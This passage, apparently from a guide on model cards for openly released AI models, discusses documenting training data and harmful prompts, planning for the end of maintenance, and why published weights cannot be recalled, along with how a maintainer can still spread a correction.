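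The description of the data should cover text written by other models, because a model trained on that text can pick up their habits or blind spots. Axios reports that Inkling's developers used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5. An institution can describe its harmful prompts by number, source and category while withholding the most dangerous ones, as the *Deep Ignorance* team did with the text it filtered out.

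The maintenance entry is easy to forget, but a university project may end when a grant runs out or a doctoral student leaves. If nobody will fix the model after a certain date, the card should include that date from the start. It should also list a suitable replacement, which Microsoft failed to do for MAI-DS-R1.

### Correcting a version that nobody can recall

A maintainer who discovers a serious fault can't recall the published weights, because each download creates a complete copy that runs without contacting the publisher. A download site could search for copies by their hashes, but changing a single weight or compressing the file changes its hash. Ending the licence wouldn't delete anyone's files either, and the MIT licence has no clause for withdrawing permission from people who follow its terms.

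A correction can still reach many users. Software often downloads the newest files under a model's name unless the user has specified an older version, so some people will get the corrected weights automatically. To reach the others, the maintainer should post a warning on the download page and message anyone who left an address. The page should keep the faulty version's number and hashes even after its files are removed, so that researchers who used it can tell which of their results to check.
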